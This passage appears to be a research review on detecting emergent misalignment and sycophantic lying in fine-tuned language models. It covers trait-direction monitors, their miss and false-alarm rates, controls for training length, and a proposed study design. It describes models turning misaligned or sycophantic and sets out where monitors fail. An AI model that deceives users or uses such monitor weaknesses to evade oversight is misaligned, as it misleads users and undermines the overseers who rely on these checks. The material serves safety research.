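A ratio above 1 suggests a change specific to harmful prompts. For honesty, the numerator could measure the change on conversations in which the user insists on a mistake, and the denominator could measure the change on the same conversations when the user is correct. The ratio is unreliable when both changes are tiny. In one 3-billion-parameter model, it reached 2.21 in early layers, where the CKA distance was below 0.035, and the paper treats that result as noise.

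### Predicting misalignment from trait directions

A more direct approach is to measure movement along directions chosen for their relevance to behaviour. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is the difference-in-means direction between a model's activations when it follows instructions to show a character trait, such as being evil, and when it follows instructions to suppress it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure can start from just a plain-language description of the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning, and that steering with them could control those changes.

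*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* extends this work from one direction to seven, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, combined them with 30 questions, and computed the direction before fine-tuning began.

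Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the last token before its reply. The movement along a trait direction d is

movement = (average now − average before training) · d

If the honesty direction is (1, 0) and the average activation moves from (2, 5) to (1, 8), the total movement is about 3.2 units, but the movement along the honesty direction is −1.

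One study trained four assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the model's answers to 72 open-ended questions. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned. A regression fitted on four training datasets then predicted the misalignment rate for 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

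| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main axis of movement among the traits | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Seven principal components of the activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
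| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9%, so the choice of traits mattered. The type of regression also mattered. The top row uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With linear regression, that row's seven directions missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%, which is worse than linear regression on the seven principal components.

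The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It also needed recalibration when conditions changed. When training updated all of a model's weights rather than just a small added set, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.

### Relevance to honesty or just the amount of training?

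Misalignment usually grows as harmful training continues, and so does almost any measure of change in the activations, so the two will correlate across checkpoints even if neither affects the other. The total size of the change, which isn't specific to any trait, had an AUROC of 0.959 in these experiments. Much of the monitor's success could therefore come from measuring how far training has gone.

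A matched control shows that this is not the whole explanation. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on stories about extreme sports, using either reckless or safety-conscious replies to the same prompts. The rate of misaligned answers reached 7.4–26.4% after the reckless training and at most 0.5% after the safe training. In Llama, the safe training moved the activations along the seven traits 72% as far as the reckless training did, but the predicted misalignment was 21% as high. The monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints across all runs.

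Longer training caused more false alarms. When the models trained for 626 steps on ordinary instructions, misalignment stayed low, but a monitor using only the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the training step as an input and including a long harmless run in the calibration data reduced the false alarm rate to 2.8% or less. However, one version that used all seven directions and the training step still flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

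Even a perfect score would show only that a measure detects misalignment, not that it detects changes in honesty. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, but this doesn't establish that it can monitor honesty. The seven directions overlap, and Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating them as separate probes for each trait. In another experiment, they varied how many weights LoRA could train. Llama's misaligned answers rose from 2% to 33%, while its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by only about three percentage points. This suggests that misalignment can grow a great deal without a similar loss of truthfulness, though the experiment used one run per setting and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true rather than whether the model is honest.

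*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* measures sycophancy. Across models and checkpoints, the change in how well activations separated sycophancy correlated at −0.78 with the change in sycophantic behaviour. For some other concepts the correlation was positive, so a change in separation doesn't by itself show which way behaviour changed. The correlation also pools checkpoints, so the amount of training could explain it.

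*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) has a better design for ruling that out. It trained Qwen3-8B to raise a representational similarity score, and trained a control with the same optimisation pressure but shuffled labels. In the main run, the score rose from 0.06 to a peak of 0.24, and the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards fell from 24.2% to a minimum of 15.1%. The control's score moved about a quarter as far, with no detectable change in attack success. The trend in the main run also reversed after step 700 while training continued, so the number of steps can't explain the whole relationship. Studies of honesty could use the same control and compare different runs at the same step.

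### What each measure can detect

The table compares nine measures on five changes that fine-tuning could make at one layer. "Scaling" multiplies every activation by one number, "rotation" turns the whole activation space, and "shift" adds one vector to every activation. "Lost distinction" makes the activations for true statements similar to those for false ones. "Changed use" leaves the layer's activations unchanged but alters how later layers respond to them. M marks results that follow from the mathematics, and E marks results with experimental support. The entries apply when there are enough examples to make sampling noise negligible.

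| Measure | Scaling | Rotation | Shift | Lost distinction | Changed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | No (M) | No (M) | No (M) | Only if it has high variance (M, E) | No (M) |
| Effective rank | No (M) | No (M) | No (M) | Usually only slightly (M) | No (M) |
| Direction cosine | No (M) | Yes, if the direction turns (M) | No (M) | Unreliable (M) | No (M) |
| Mahalanobis cosine, frozen and refit probe | No (M) | Yes, if the scores change (M) | No (M) | Unreliable (M) | No (M) |
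| Frozen probe | Cutoff only (M) | Yes, if large (M, E) | Cutoff only (M) | Yes (M) | No (M) |
| Refit probe | No (M) | No (M) | No (M) | Yes (M, E) | No (M) |
| Subspace overlap | No (M) | Yes, if the subspace moves (M) | No (M) | Unreliable (M) | No (M) |
| Crosscoder length score | Yes, unless rescaled first (M) | No (M) | No (M) | Possibly, as a base-only feature | No (M) |
| Steering with the base direction | Possibly a weaker effect | Yes, if large (M) | Depends on later layers | Unreliable (M) | Yes, if they use that direction differently (M) |

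Direction cosine is unreliable for detecting that a model has stopped separating true statements from false ones, because the new difference in means is then only noise and can point anywhere. If the separation only weakens, the cosine may stay at 1. Steering is also unreliable for detecting this loss, because later layers may still respond to a direction that the model no longer uses to separate true statements from false ones.

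The entry for Mahalanobis cosine assumes that researchers compare a frozen probe with a refit one. Ying and colleagues instead compared probes for facts with probes for sycophantic lies within each model, and the result of that comparison would stay the same if the whole space rotated.

Only steering can detect a change in how later layers use the information in a layer's activations. The other measures are computed from the activations themselves, so they give the same results if the activations haven't changed. Measuring a later layer might reveal that something has changed, but not which earlier information that layer had stopped using. Steering, a refit probe, and a frozen probe with its original cutoff together cover all five changes. CKA and effective rank add little when the question is about honesty.

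### A study that would isolate helpfulness

To isolate the effect of helpfulness, researchers would start every run from the same base model and change only the training data. One group of runs would use SFT on replies that raters chose for helpfulness alone. The control group would be placebo models, as described earlier, trained on dialogue in which nobody asks for help. Both groups would use the same number of examples, tokens and steps, and the same learning rate.

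Preference optimisation allows a more closely matched control. Two groups of models could start from the same SFT model and train on the same pairs of replies, one with the real preferences and the other with randomly assigned ones. Random preferences tend to cancel out, so the control group's weights may change less. Researchers should therefore compare the groups after equal amounts of weight change as well as after equal numbers of training steps.

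The helpfulness runs and the controls each need several random seeds. With three of each, every helpfulness run would show a larger change than every control one time in 20 by chance alone. With five of each, that would happen one time in 252.

Every model would read identical conversations in a plain-text format that the base model can follow. Researchers would record activations from all layers, because fine-tuning doesn't change every layer equally. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest changes in the later layers of four models. Each model would also write its own replies, since some changes may appear only when it generates text.

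The behavioural tests would begin with repeated neutral questions. The user would then suggest a wrong answer to questions the model gets right, and a right answer to questions it gets wrong, so that researchers can tell honesty from correctness. A third test could check whether the model volunteers an unwelcome fact or leaves it out to please the user.

Before interpreting any result, researchers should confirm that their measures can detect known changes. They could create these changes in a copy of the base model's activations by rotating them or by removing the distinction between true and false statements. Removing one direction would not be enough, because Ying and colleagues found at least five orthogonal directions that each separated true from false across all their domains. Researchers would have to remove a direction, fit a new probe and repeat until no probe worked. In some runs,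 they should also train the model to be sycophantic, as Wang and colleagues did, because a measure that misses sycophancy that was trained deliberately is unlikely to detect a side effect of helpfulness training.

Researchers would run the causal tests by steering each model along the base model's directions and exchanging activations between models. Almudévar and Ortega show that two layers can count as functionally equivalent only if the exchange works both ways. Du and colleagues found that the exchange often worked only from the base model to the post-trained one.

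| Helpfulness runs compared with controls | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| More sycophantic lies, and refit probes can't detect them | Training removed the distinction, or encoded it in a form the probes miss |
| More sycophantic lies, which refit probes detect but frozen probes don't | The distinction moved |
| More sycophantic lies, which both probes detect, and the base model's later layers give honest answers from the same activations | Later layers use the distinction differently |
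| More wrong answers, even to neutral questions | The model's knowledge changed, so the errors may be sincere |
| Equally large increases in lying | Fine-tuning in general is responsible, not helpfulness |
| No difference in behaviour or activations | Any change from the base model is a general effect of fine-tuning |
| Same behaviour, but a larger change in activations | The change is irrelevant to honesty, or matters only in situations the tests didn't cover |

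Even if the distinction moved and lying increased, the move might not have caused the lying. Researchers could test this by replacing only the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that carries the distinction with the same part of the base model's. If the lies stopped, and replacing an unrelated part of the same size had no such effect, the move probably contributed to the lying. If the lies continued, the move was more likely a side effect of the same training, although the model could also have another way to produce the lies.
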